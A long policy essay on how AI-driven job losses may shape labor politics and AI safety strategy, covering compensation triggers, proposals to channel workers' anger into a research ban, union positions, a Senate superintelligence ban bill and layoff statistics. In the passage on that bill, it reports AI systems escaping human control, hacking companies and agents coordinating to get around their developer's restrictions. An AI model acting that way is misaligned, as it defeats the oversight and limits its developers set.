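A trigger also gives companies a reason to hide job losses. Saunders cites reporting by the journalist Jasmine Sun that OpenAI's Chris Lehane stopped the release of internal research, including work on long-run economic forecasts. When a reader raised this danger at Free Systems, Hall answered that the government should improve its own surveys, which do not depend on the companies. He also suggested that cryptography could prove that companies had handed over complete usage data. The same reader then worried that workers might wrongly blame AI for their dismissal. Hall said he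 would ignore the workers' explanations and compare the tasks in the lost jobs with those AI was taking over.

Even with honest data, a trigger tied to total unemployment could miss the graduates whom the accounting firm never hired. Official statistics count graduates who are looking for work as unemployed, even if they have never had a job. But a graduate who settles for shifts in a café counts as employed, and one who gives up looking and goes back to university is not counted as unemployed.

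Young people who keep looking for work would barely raise the national unemployment rate. The economists' forecasts put unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 two points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow. If this group makes up a tenth of the labor force, that difference adds only 0.2 points to the national rate. For the group alone to raise the national rate by two points, its own rate would have to rise by 20 points, from 9 percent to 29.

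The trigger could miss older workers too. The economists expected 61.5 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030 if progress is slow, but only 59.3 percent if it is rapid. In a population of 270 million adults, their forecasts imply about 7 million fewer people in work under rapid progress than under slow progress. Only about 1.3 million of them would be counted as unemployed, because the rest would have stopped looking for work or never started. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that unemployment could stay below Hall's threshold while millions of jobs disappeared.

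A law could use other indicators, such as youth unemployment or the share of people in each age group who have a job. The share with a job would reflect people who had stopped looking for work, though not the graduate in the café. Either indicator could set off payments in a recession that AI did not cause. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring proof that AI was responsible, but then displaced workers would have to wait for measurements that Hall says do not yet exist.

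## The view that anger over jobs can win support for slowing AI

Hall wants governments to agree on compensation before many people lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that anger over job loss will lead to an international ban on frontier AI research. They worry that generous support, if it comes too early, could calm that anger before anyone uses it to push for a ban.

### From layoffs to a research ban

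Sterri and Skjelbred start from the claim that humanity may not survive advanced AI without a long-lasting ban on developing it. They take this claim from *AI Survival Stories* (2025), in which the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggest that ordinary safety work could backfire by preventing small accidents, because the public may never support a ban if it never sees an accident. The three philosophers therefore consider letting some accidents happen and using them to campaign for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred use "ban" broadly, to include a temporary moratorium that gives researchers time to make AI safe.

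A ban would need wide support for years, because governments would have to keep enforcing it. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents can create that support. Developers can dismiss a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and after a very large one it may be too late to act. A dangerous AI system might also give no warning, behaving well until it is too powerful to stop.

Sterri and Skjelbred think job loss would be a better warning, because nobody could dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. If AI replaces workers quickly, people will need time to find other jobs or learn new skills. Some may not try, because they expect AI to take the next job before they are ready for it. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to become angry, like the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. They think this anger depends on how quickly jobs disappear, because a slow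 change would let governments and employers placate people with small concessions.

Someone then has to organize the angry workers. Sterri and Skjelbred think unions could coordinate across borders better than safety organizations, which consist of a small elite. Workers in countries where AI spreads later might join because they can see what is coming, and so might small businesses if automation threatened them too. Once the employment crisis was undeniable, this movement would demand that governments freeze AI at its current level. Workers would want the freeze to protect their jobs, but it would also reduce the risk of extinction.

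This strategy requires mass job loss to come before AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity. It may not, because firms adopt new technology slowly, while a developer can train a dangerous model without waiting for anyone to use it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that training is so expensive that investors will want to see profitable products along the way, so automation should spread first. But developers can earn a great deal without causing mass unemployment, by selling to programmers and lawyers who use their models and keep their jobs, and some investors may pay for the next model on the promise of later profits.

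### Relying on people's hardship

The plan requires safety advocates to let people lose their jobs, and perhaps to make this happen faster. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They say this might mean, in the short run, supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income. They note that businesses have been slow to adopt AI, and conclude that accelerating automation may be the right approach for quite some time.

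Many people would object that it is wrong to cause or even allow serious harm to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. Sterri and Skjelbred grant that their strategy is ethically dubious, but point out that society already accepts automation. Business ethicists usually assume that a firm may replace workers with machines when this is profitable, as long as it gives them proper notice. Most people accept the harm because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. Sterri and Skjelbred consider their strategy far better than deliberately using accidents, which they place closer to terrorism.

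Their reply depends on the long-run benefits of automation, which are supposed to make up for the short-run losses, but a research ban would stop AI before many of those benefits arrived. A laid-off accountant would bear the losses so that other people could be persuaded to halt automation. Also, even if her employer is permitted to replace her to get cheaper audits, that permission does not obviously extend to an activist who campaigns against her unemployment benefits because she would be more useful to him angry.

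Advocates could avoid most of this objection by leaving the pace of automation alone, supporting the people automation harms, and organizing those who are willing. But if Sterri and Skjelbred are right that relief prevents mobilization, the advocates would have a smaller movement.

Mass unemployment could also make the world more dangerous, as Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge. Skilled people without work might be more willing to misuse AI. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who would never cooperate on a ban, and rising international tension could increase the risk of nuclear war. Sterri and Skjelbred want enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos, and they think this balance may not be hard to find at present. Expecting advocates to find it seems optimistic, since they control neither the technology nor the economy.

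Workers would have little reason to trust or follow an organization that had tried to hasten their layoffs. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some safety advocates would push automation forward while others built alliances with labor. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out. Being found out would defeat the purpose, and the idea has already been published in a philosophy journal.

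### Helping workers without slowing AI

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* starts from the same worry about jobs but recommends almost the opposite. Its authors, three researchers in the United States, want governments to relieve the hardship through better unemployment insurance, social safety nets and retraining. They criticize safety researchers for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophes while neglecting AI's effects on people's working lives.

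They give two reasons why this belongs within AI safety. The first is that people have some control over society because it depends on their work and other participation, and they would have less if AI replaced them. The second draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden catastrophe, such as AI seizing power, from one that builds up as AI gradually weakens the economy and other institutions. Growing inequality could be an early stage of the gradual kind. Most of the paper's evidence concerns this early stage. For example, it cites a finding that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared. That suggests freelancers lost work, but it isn't evidence on whether such losses lead to catastrophe.

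The authors see some logic in slowing AI but reject it, mainly because development could move elsewhere. They would rather change who benefits. They propose licensing schemes that pay writers and artists when developers train models on their work, and they want workers to have a say in AI policy. They also ask researchers to release *open weights*, the files that let anyone download and run a model. This could make a research ban harder to enforce, because no government can recall every copy. So a person can believe that AI safety should protect workers and still oppose what Sterri and Skjelbred want.

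### What workers would gain from a ban

Angry workers might not ask for a freeze on AI research. Suppose the graduates whom the accounting firm never hired form a movement. The agents that do their work already exist, so a freeze on training new models would not restore any openings. A rule that a human must check every invoice would restore some, and compensation would help with the rent. The firm's senior accountants have more to gain from a freeze, because they still have jobs and fear the next model will replace them. The people with the most reason to be angry therefore have less reason to demand a freeze than people who haven't lost anything yet.

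Unions can also win deployment limits without a new law. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, has negotiated rules on AI in its contracts with employers. A film studio can agree not to replace writers with AI, but it has no control over research at an AI company, so a union that wants to stop that research has to persuade a government.

Compensation might even give workers a reason to oppose a ban. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders has proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. If such payments rose with the companies' profits, recipients would want AI to keep growing. The effect might be small, since $1,000 is little compared with a lost salary. According to Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, Liz Shuler, president of the largest American union federation,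 doubts that public stakes are the best way to help workers.

### What unions have asked for

Union demands in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned how employers use AI. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published a set of principles, *Artificial Intelligence*, that called for enforceable rules on safe and fair use and for the right to bargain with employers over AI. The federation also wanted workers to have a say in research and development. That would give them some influence over what developers build, but the aim was technology that makes jobs better and safer.

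In April 2026 several union leaders joined Sanders to criticize "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, said the working class must get its fair share of the profits, and that he has been pressing for a 32-hour week. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, has called for a human safety driver in every robotaxi. O'Brien's demand would limit deployment, while Fain's demands fit well with rapid progress in AI, since higher productivity would make a shorter week easier to afford. National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* quotes Shuler as saying "What we are is anti-greed" after she told an audience at the club that workers are not against technology.

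Later that year, unions made similar demands at their conventions. Speakers at the AFL-CIO's June convention attacked software that monitors workers, digital copies of performers and discriminatory algorithms. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026) opposed AI tools that replace workers. The public employees' union AFSCME, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), objected that officials facing budget shortfalls were using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

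A moratorium on new data centers would come closer to limiting AI development, because it would restrict the computing power available for training. Several union leaders at the June convention opposed one, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Construction unions expect good jobs from building data centers, which a moratorium would take away. Some workers already earn their living from the growth of frontier AI, so they may not join the united opposition that Sterri and Skjelbred imagine.

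Some labor organizations have nevertheless endorsed a limit on AI development itself. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed it.

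Signing required little of the unions, however. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* asks signatories only to "agree with the spirit" of its 33 principles, which range from child safety to corporate liability. A ban on superintelligence would also take no construction jobs from union members today, unlike a moratorium on data centers. The endorsement may still be sincere, but it falls short of the worldwide labor campaign that an enforceable ban would need.

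AI safety advocates have also supported labor. In the spring of 2026, the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter from 40 organizations asking Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI, later added its name, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

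### Three courses for safety advocates

Leicht saw three options for safety advocates (siding with threatened workers, siding with the developers, or staying neutral) and did not recommend any of them.

Some advocates want to slow AI so that safety research can catch up, and an alliance with workers whose jobs AI threatens could bring them the votes. Leicht's precedent for such an alliance is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. Its supporters approached SAG-AFTRA, whose members had a different worry, that AI could imitate their faces and voices. The union urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it in September 2024. That same month he signed two laws the union wanted, which restrict the use of digital copies of performers.

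SAG-AFTRA got the limits on AI deployment that it wanted. The safety advocates gained a powerful ally, but the governor vetoed their bill, SB 1047. Politicians were able to satisfy the union without giving its allies anything. Still, one veto is too little evidence to judge whether such alliances work, since AI companies had lobbied hard against the bill and the union's support may have helped it reach the governor. The relationship also lasted, with SAG-AFTRA signing the declaration against superintelligence 18 months later.

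Leicht thought such an alliance would also make it harder to convince officials such as David Sacks that safety belongs in a pro-technology agenda. Advocates could instead ally with the developers' side, which many would find natural because they expect enormous benefits from AI if it is safe. They would not need a mass movement if the party in power came to see safety as part of its own program. Leicht thought this hope explained why some advocates put faith in Elon Musk and tried to "speak Republican". But if voters later turned against AI, a new government might treat safety advocates as part of the industry it was elected to control.

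The two sides have become harder to tell apart since he wrote. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that by September 2026 Musk, Altman and Amodei were all at odds with Trump because he resisted calls for more oversight. An advocate who sided with the three executives on regulation would now be opposing the administration.

Staying neutral would let advocates take their ideas to both parties. Leicht thinks this might work for modest technical measures. But politicians would find a slowdown, a large international organization or an expensive research program too politically risky to pass without public pressure. Neutrality is also fragile, because a few organizations that openly took sides could make the whole movement look partisan. Other safety groups cannot prevent such choices, and the Future of Life Institute's signature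 on the labor letter is a small example.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which comes close to what Sterri and Skjelbred want. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons.

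Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit their plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Without them, development could move abroad.

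Read literally, the first definition would cover AI able to do most kinds of office work, so the ban could save a great many jobs. The sponsors did not use this argument when they announced the bill. Their press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is about loss of control and never mentions employment. It describes AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped human control and hacked other companies, and more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. When the sponsors released the bill's text three weeks later, Sanders compared the danger to Chernobyl and a global pandemic.

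He had relied much more on the threat to jobs in March, when he proposed the data center moratorium. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quote Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs and Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work. The bill would have kept the moratorium in place until safeguards ensured, among other things, that workers shared in the economic gains.

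Sanders combined the two arguments in a Senate speech on December 2, calling AI a national emergency. He warned of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", but his greatest concern was the future of humanity, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). His prepared remarks, reported before the speech in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026), cited the midterms as proof that voters were unhappy about AI and its effect on their jobs. He used fear of job loss to show that the public wanted action, but argued for a ban mainly because of the danger of losing control of AI.

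This is closer to the strategy that Sterri and Skjelbred rejected. They feared that AI might give no warning before a catastrophe, but the incidents that Sanders cites came before any mass unemployment. The public may also agree with him without hearing about jobs. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. Neither poll shows that people would base their votes on the issue, and anger over jobs might still persuade them to.

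The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump opposes limits of this kind and could veto it. Not everyone in the safety movement supports the bill either. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the declaration but declined to endorse the bill, calling for "a more measured approach". Sanders also expects to lead the Senate committee responsible for labor, where he could ask union leaders at hearings whether they want his ban or only the workplace rules they have asked for so far.

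## The view that safety plans can leave labor politics out

Sterri and Skjelbred would build a safety plan around anger over jobs. Other planners might prefer to ignore labor politics and assume that today's politics will last. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz have each made part of the case for this. The rest is that AI may automate its own development before it displaces many office workers, and that legislatures may act too slowly to matter.

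### Holding the world still

Karnofsky proposed nearcasting because the same action can help or harm, depending on how AI develops. A leading company should slow down and test more if the main danger is AI that its developers cannot control, but the same delay could be a disaster if the main danger is that a worse actor builds the technology first. Planners may need a specific situation in mind to choose between these courses.

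He therefore imagined a company called Magma that is about a year away from transformative AI. Magma can hold back a system for six to 24 months without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one. A researcher can then ask which tests Magma should run in that time. That question would be much harder to answer if politics could also change. If there were five open political questions, such as who controls Congress or whether a token tax exists, and each had three possible answers, the researcher would have to plan for 243 worlds.

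This is a good reason to start by assuming that politics stays fixed, but Karnofsky recognized that the analysis shouldn't stop there. If the world has barely changed when transformative AI is only a year away, the transition must be extremely fast, and he thought the real one would probably be slower. A slower transition would give AI more time to affect employment and voters more time to react.

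Magma's freedom to delay also depends on its revenue, rivals and government, and anger over jobs could change all three. A planner could start to account for this without modeling 243 worlds, by repeating the exercise with a government elected to protect jobs and seeing which advice still works.

The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more politics can change first. If it arrives by the end of 2027, the United States will probably have the same president as now and a Congress that voters have already chosen, so it is reasonable to guess that politics will stay the same. Over ten years the country will hold three presidential elections, and its politics would change even if no one lost a job to AI.

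### The scale of advanced AI

Mowshowitz made his objection in *AI #102*, a February 2025 issue of his newsletter. He was answering Leicht's *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* (2025), which compared AI with nuclear power, an impressive technology that politics kept from wider use. Leicht feared that AI would face a similar backlash through the midterms, state laws or a Democratic victory in 2028.

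Leicht had warned that political upheaval could damage the distribution of AI's benefits for years. Mowshowitz replied that smarter-than-human AI might arrive before the next presidential election, and that people would then face losing control over their future, or extinction. He said that in that situation, Leicht's concern would not even cross his mind. It would be "too late for the pebbles to vote", meaning that what people thought and feared would probably matter very little.

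Mowshowitz also doubted that workers would resist much. He had expected far more opposition from doctors and lawyers, and he saw essentially none from programmers, although AI had spread further in their profession than in any other. Leicht cited the American longshoremen's union, which had blocked port automation. Mowshowitz answered that longshoremen have unusual bargaining power and legal protection, and that they had resisted just before a presidential election.

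In June 2026 he applied the same reasoning to Leicht and Ball's platform. He agreed that the tax system should treat AI and labor equally and was open to subsidizing junior jobs. But he thought such measures could solve the problem only if people remained highly productive while AI made everyone richer, a scenario he does not expect. Otherwise, he wrote, "we likely have bigger problems". If people somehow stayed in control, governments could still redistribute income, but the jobs would disappear or become largely fake.

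Leicht had already replied to the original objection in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, where he called it "dangerously mistaken". He agreed that politics is not the main challenge of AGI, but argued that even if AI is about to transform everything, politics helps determine which interventions are feasible and how fast AI develops, and therefore what future follows. He thought the coding tools of early 2025 were not yet good enough to displace programmers. A month later, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he added that if human-level AI disrupted political institutions, society would be unprepared for further progress.

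Leicht's reply seems right about the period before AI escapes human control, which is when a safety plan can still help. Even if one powerful model could kill everyone, a government that wants to inspect all such models still needs legal authority, money and staff. Mowshowitz's point about the pebbles applies mainly to the period after AI escapes control. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that nobody needs human campaigners or policy experts if AGI is better at both jobs, but people still have to do those jobs until AGI arrives.

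Mowshowitz does expect politics to matter before then. In the same newsletter he wrote that the public really hates AI, and that an anti-AI party would have a large advantage in 2028 if the election happened more or less normally. He expected such a party to oppose AI for the wrong reasons. His objection is better read as a claim about what safety advocates should work on than as a forecast that labor politics will have no effect.

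Job loss may also be part of the larger danger, because people lose influence when nobody needs their work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expects AI to outcompete people at investing, persuasion and political strategy as well. It says that losing paid work alone would be an enormous upheaval but would probably not lead to extinction. This partly supports Mowshowitz, because a law that protected paychecks would not prevent the other losses. But a plan that ignored employment would miss the part of the problem people are likely to notice first.

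The argument from scale is strongest if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within months, leaving governments no time to act. Mowshowitz also considers a slower path where people keep control and AI does not rapidly improve itself. He thinks people might then keep many of their jobs for 10 to 20 years, with unemployment rising steadily in the second half. He would put off protecting jobs until necessary, because governments can deal with unemployment as it appears but cannot undo a loss of control. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but on the slower path safety advocates would still spend a decade or more working in a country where jobs were a growing political issue.

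### AI research before office work

In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Karnofsky argued that AI could transform the world before it caused lasting mass unemployment. If AI replaced America's more than three million truck drivers, he would expect them to find other jobs. To keep them out of work permanently, AI would have to outperform them at essentially everything employers pay for, including caring for people and intricate manual work. AI that automates science might not need those abilities, so it could speed up research enormously without making anyone unemployable.

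Automation could plausibly begin with AI research, because much of the research takes place on computers and a developer can use its own model as soon as it works. An accounting firm would first have to buy the technology, reorganize its audits and persuade its clients to accept the result. AI might therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while the national unemployment rate still looked normal.

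Some evidence from 2026 supports this. *Recursive AI Goes Public & The Backlash Gets Lawyers* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its production systems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had joined the company in May. A comment on *AI #169* quotes press reports that he would use Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The technology analyst Evans (2026) reported that Anthropic's new models would deliberately give users weaker help with building frontier AI. The company presumably thought this help was valuable enough to restrict.

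This evidence shows that AI does much of the work inside a leading laboratory, but not how much faster the research goes. A count of code leaves out who chose the experiments and who interpreted the results. Suppose that writing code takes up 40 percent of the time on a research project, and AI reduces this to nothing. The project still takes 60 percent as long, so research goes only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic itself warned that verification and governance might become the bottleneck.

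The evidence also does not show that AI research will be automated before other work, because Anthropic sells its coding models to other companies. Adoption is not slow everywhere. Sugi (2026), in *This Week in AI*, a briefing for programmers, noted that Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI coding budget in four months. Amodei, whose company provides much of the evidence for automated research, does not expect AI to displace office workers only after it automates research. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, he has predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The Carnegie Endowment also quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses.

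A more basic problem is that even short periods of unemployment can affect politics. Karnofsky set temporary job loss aside because he saw no reason to expect AI to cause a kind much different from ordinary job turnover. That makes sense for his question about lasting unemployment. But a rise in unemployment of two percentage points, Hall's threshold for a backlash, could last three years and decide an election before everyone found work again.

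Employers can also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not it can do the work yet. By early 2025 the payments company Klarna had stopped hiring and cut its staff by 20 percent, and its chief executive said that AI could already do every human job. Mowshowitz thought this claim was obviously false and presumed that the company's dealings with unions were part of the explanation.

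Pressure to act can build before economists agree that there is a problem. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others, including executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a statement on AI and jobs, as reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). A month earlier, half of the 16 leading economists in a Wall Street Journal survey had expected no net change in jobs. The signatures are not evidence of what voters think, however.

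The decisive period could pass unnoticed only if automated research produced transformative AI within months, before employers made large job cuts in anticipation. If automated research speeds up progress gradually over several years, offices will have time to adopt the same models.

### How long a law would take

Even if unemployment rises first, a law may come too late to affect transformative AI. A rough American timetable shows how long the delay could be. It assumes that AI starts to raise unemployment in January 2027, and that Congress acts only after unemployment has risen two percentage points and voters have had a chance to respond in an election.

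In the quick version, unemployment rises about as fast as it did in 2008, when it rose more than two percentage points within the year. The new Congress then passes a law in six months, and officials need six more to put it into effect. In the slow version, the rise takes two years and Congress needs 18 months. That is how long it took after Barack Obama became president to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Officials then need another year to write the rules.

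| Step | Quick version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment starts to rise | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| The rise reaches two points | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Voters elect a new Congress | November 2028 | November 2030 |
| The new Congress meets | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| The president signs a law | July 2029 | July 2032 |
| The rules take effect | January 2030 | July 2033 |

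The whole process takes three years in the quick version and six and a half in the slow one. Much of the difference comes from the election calendar. In the slow version, unemployment reaches the threshold two months after the 2028 election, so voters wait almost two years for another. That election is also a midterm, so voters cannot use it to remove a president who vetoes the law.

If smarter-than-human AI arrives before November 2028, as Mowshowitz thought possible, the law comes too late in both versions. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the law is in force in the quick version, but Congress has barely started work on it in the slow one. By 2035 the rules have been in force for at least a year in either version, so a plan that assumed they would never come would be badly out of date.

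Congress could act without waiting for an election. Mowshowitz doubted in 2025 that Democrats could force AI regulation on Trump after the midterms. That doubt still looks reasonable unless Trump wants a law himself, because even a party that controls both chambers needs two-thirds of each to override a veto. An emergency can change a president's mind quickly. In March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, Trump signed the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. But extra money for the unemployed is easier to agree on than rules for AI developers, because the benefit system already exists.

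The executive branch can act even faster. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. According to Sugi, a government directive on export controls had made it unavailable by June 12. Evans reports that later that month the government let about 100 named American companies and agencies use Anthropic's latest models, while new OpenAI models ran into the same restrictions. Export controls would be poorly suited to protecting accounting jobs, but the episode shows that a government can stop the release of a model within days.

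Local governments and unions can also act without Congress. A county can refuse a data center before anyone nearby has lost a job to AI, although the developer may build it elsewhere. Leicht pointed out that the longshoremen used their own bargaining power to delay port automation.

Fast government action can also be careless. Evans complained that unqualified officials were banning and unbanning AI products with no process or transparency. He also mocked safety advocates who had asked for restrictions for years and then disliked the ones they got. Advocates who leave politics out of their plans may therefore still face government intervention, but have less influence over its form. Leicht argued in the April 2025 essay *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster AI progress provokes more backlash. If so, short timelines make a hasty order more likely, as well as leaving too little time to pass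 a law.

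## How many jobs AI has displaced so far

Hall and Leicht disagree about how much job loss it would take to change politics, and nobody has a reliable count of the jobs lost to AI so far. News reports usually quote the number of layoffs attributed to AI. That number can differ widely from the number of existing jobs AI has eliminated, and it leaves out hiring that never happened, as at the accounting firm.

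American employers have attributed about 214,000 announced job cuts to AI since 2023. Payroll records show no widespread loss of existing jobs, but they do show that employers have hired fewer young people for occupations exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

### What employers announce

The best-known count of layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). That brought the AI-attributed total to 142,393 for the year and 214,218 since 2023, so about two thirds of these cuts were announced in 2026.

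Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in total from January to November, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. AI's share of the total rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent because employers blamed AI much more often and cut fewer jobs for other reasons. More than half of the overall decline came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92 percent.

Challenger adds up the layoffs employers announce and records the reasons they give. It does not check whether AI was the cause or whether the cuts take place. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. The company could change the plan over the next four years, and some of those workers may retire or leave anyway.

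A single company's layoff plan can dominate a month's figures. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had more cuts than any other state. This helps explain why the number of cuts employers attribute to AI swings so widely, from a record 38,579 in May to only 1,265 in October. May and November together account for about 42 percent of the year's AI total. The figure also depends on how companies describe their plans, since a firm that is both short of money and buying AI could give either as its reason.

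Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's total is slightly higher only because it includes November. Without that month it is about 193,000, roughly 15,000 below Goldman's count, which covers a slightly shorter period. The two agree closely on October, so the gap must come from earlier months. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, notes that the bank has not shown how it counts. Goldman and Challenger may differ because they treat layoffs with several stated reasons differently.

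### How large the numbers are

These totals are small compared with the American labor force of about 167 million. They are also small compared with ordinary layoffs and discharges, which have come to roughly 1.7 million a month in recent years, according to the government's survey of employers. Most of those never appear in Challenger's count, because few employers announce layoffs publicly.

| Measure | People | Share of the labor force |
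|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed cuts, November 2026 | 20,992 | 0.01% |
| AI-attributed cuts, January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 0.09% |
| AI-attributed cuts since 2023 | 214,218 | 0.13% |
| All announced cuts, January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 0.41% |
| Layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month | about 1.7 million | 1% |
| A two-point rise in unemployment | about 3.3 million | 2% |

If everyone in Challenger's AI total had lost their job and was still looking for work, unemployment would be about 0.13 percentage points higher. Hall's threshold for a backlash is two points, about 15 times as much.

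The unemployment rate was only 4 percent in November. But payrolls shrank by 6,000 when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Neither figure shows how many jobs AI has taken, because employers could have had many reasons to stop hiring.

In June, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, as Lichtenberg reports. At that rate, the loss would be about 130,000 jobs in a year, or less than a tenth of a percent of the labor force. The bank thinks the losses are mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished,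 and laid-off graphic designers are unlikely to get them.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

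Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed groups ended up with about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start).

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign that more of them were losing or leaving their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mostly to assist their own work. One would expect this pattern if many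 employers were behaving like the accounting firm.

The paper updates a well-known 2025 study that reported a 13 percent decline. Comparing 13 percent with 19 percent overstates how much the gap has grown, because the researchers changed their main measure. The old one adjusted for whatever else was happening at each firm, so that a company shrinking for unrelated reasons would not count as evidence about AI. Under the new measure, which drops this adjustment, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

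Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) warn in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that they have not shown AI to be the cause of the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the choice of method.

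Movement between occupations is another reason not to read the 19 percent as a share of jobs lost. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may become a hotel receptionist or an electrician's apprentice. If the new job is less exposed to AI, her move lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group, so the gap widens by more than the one job she missed.

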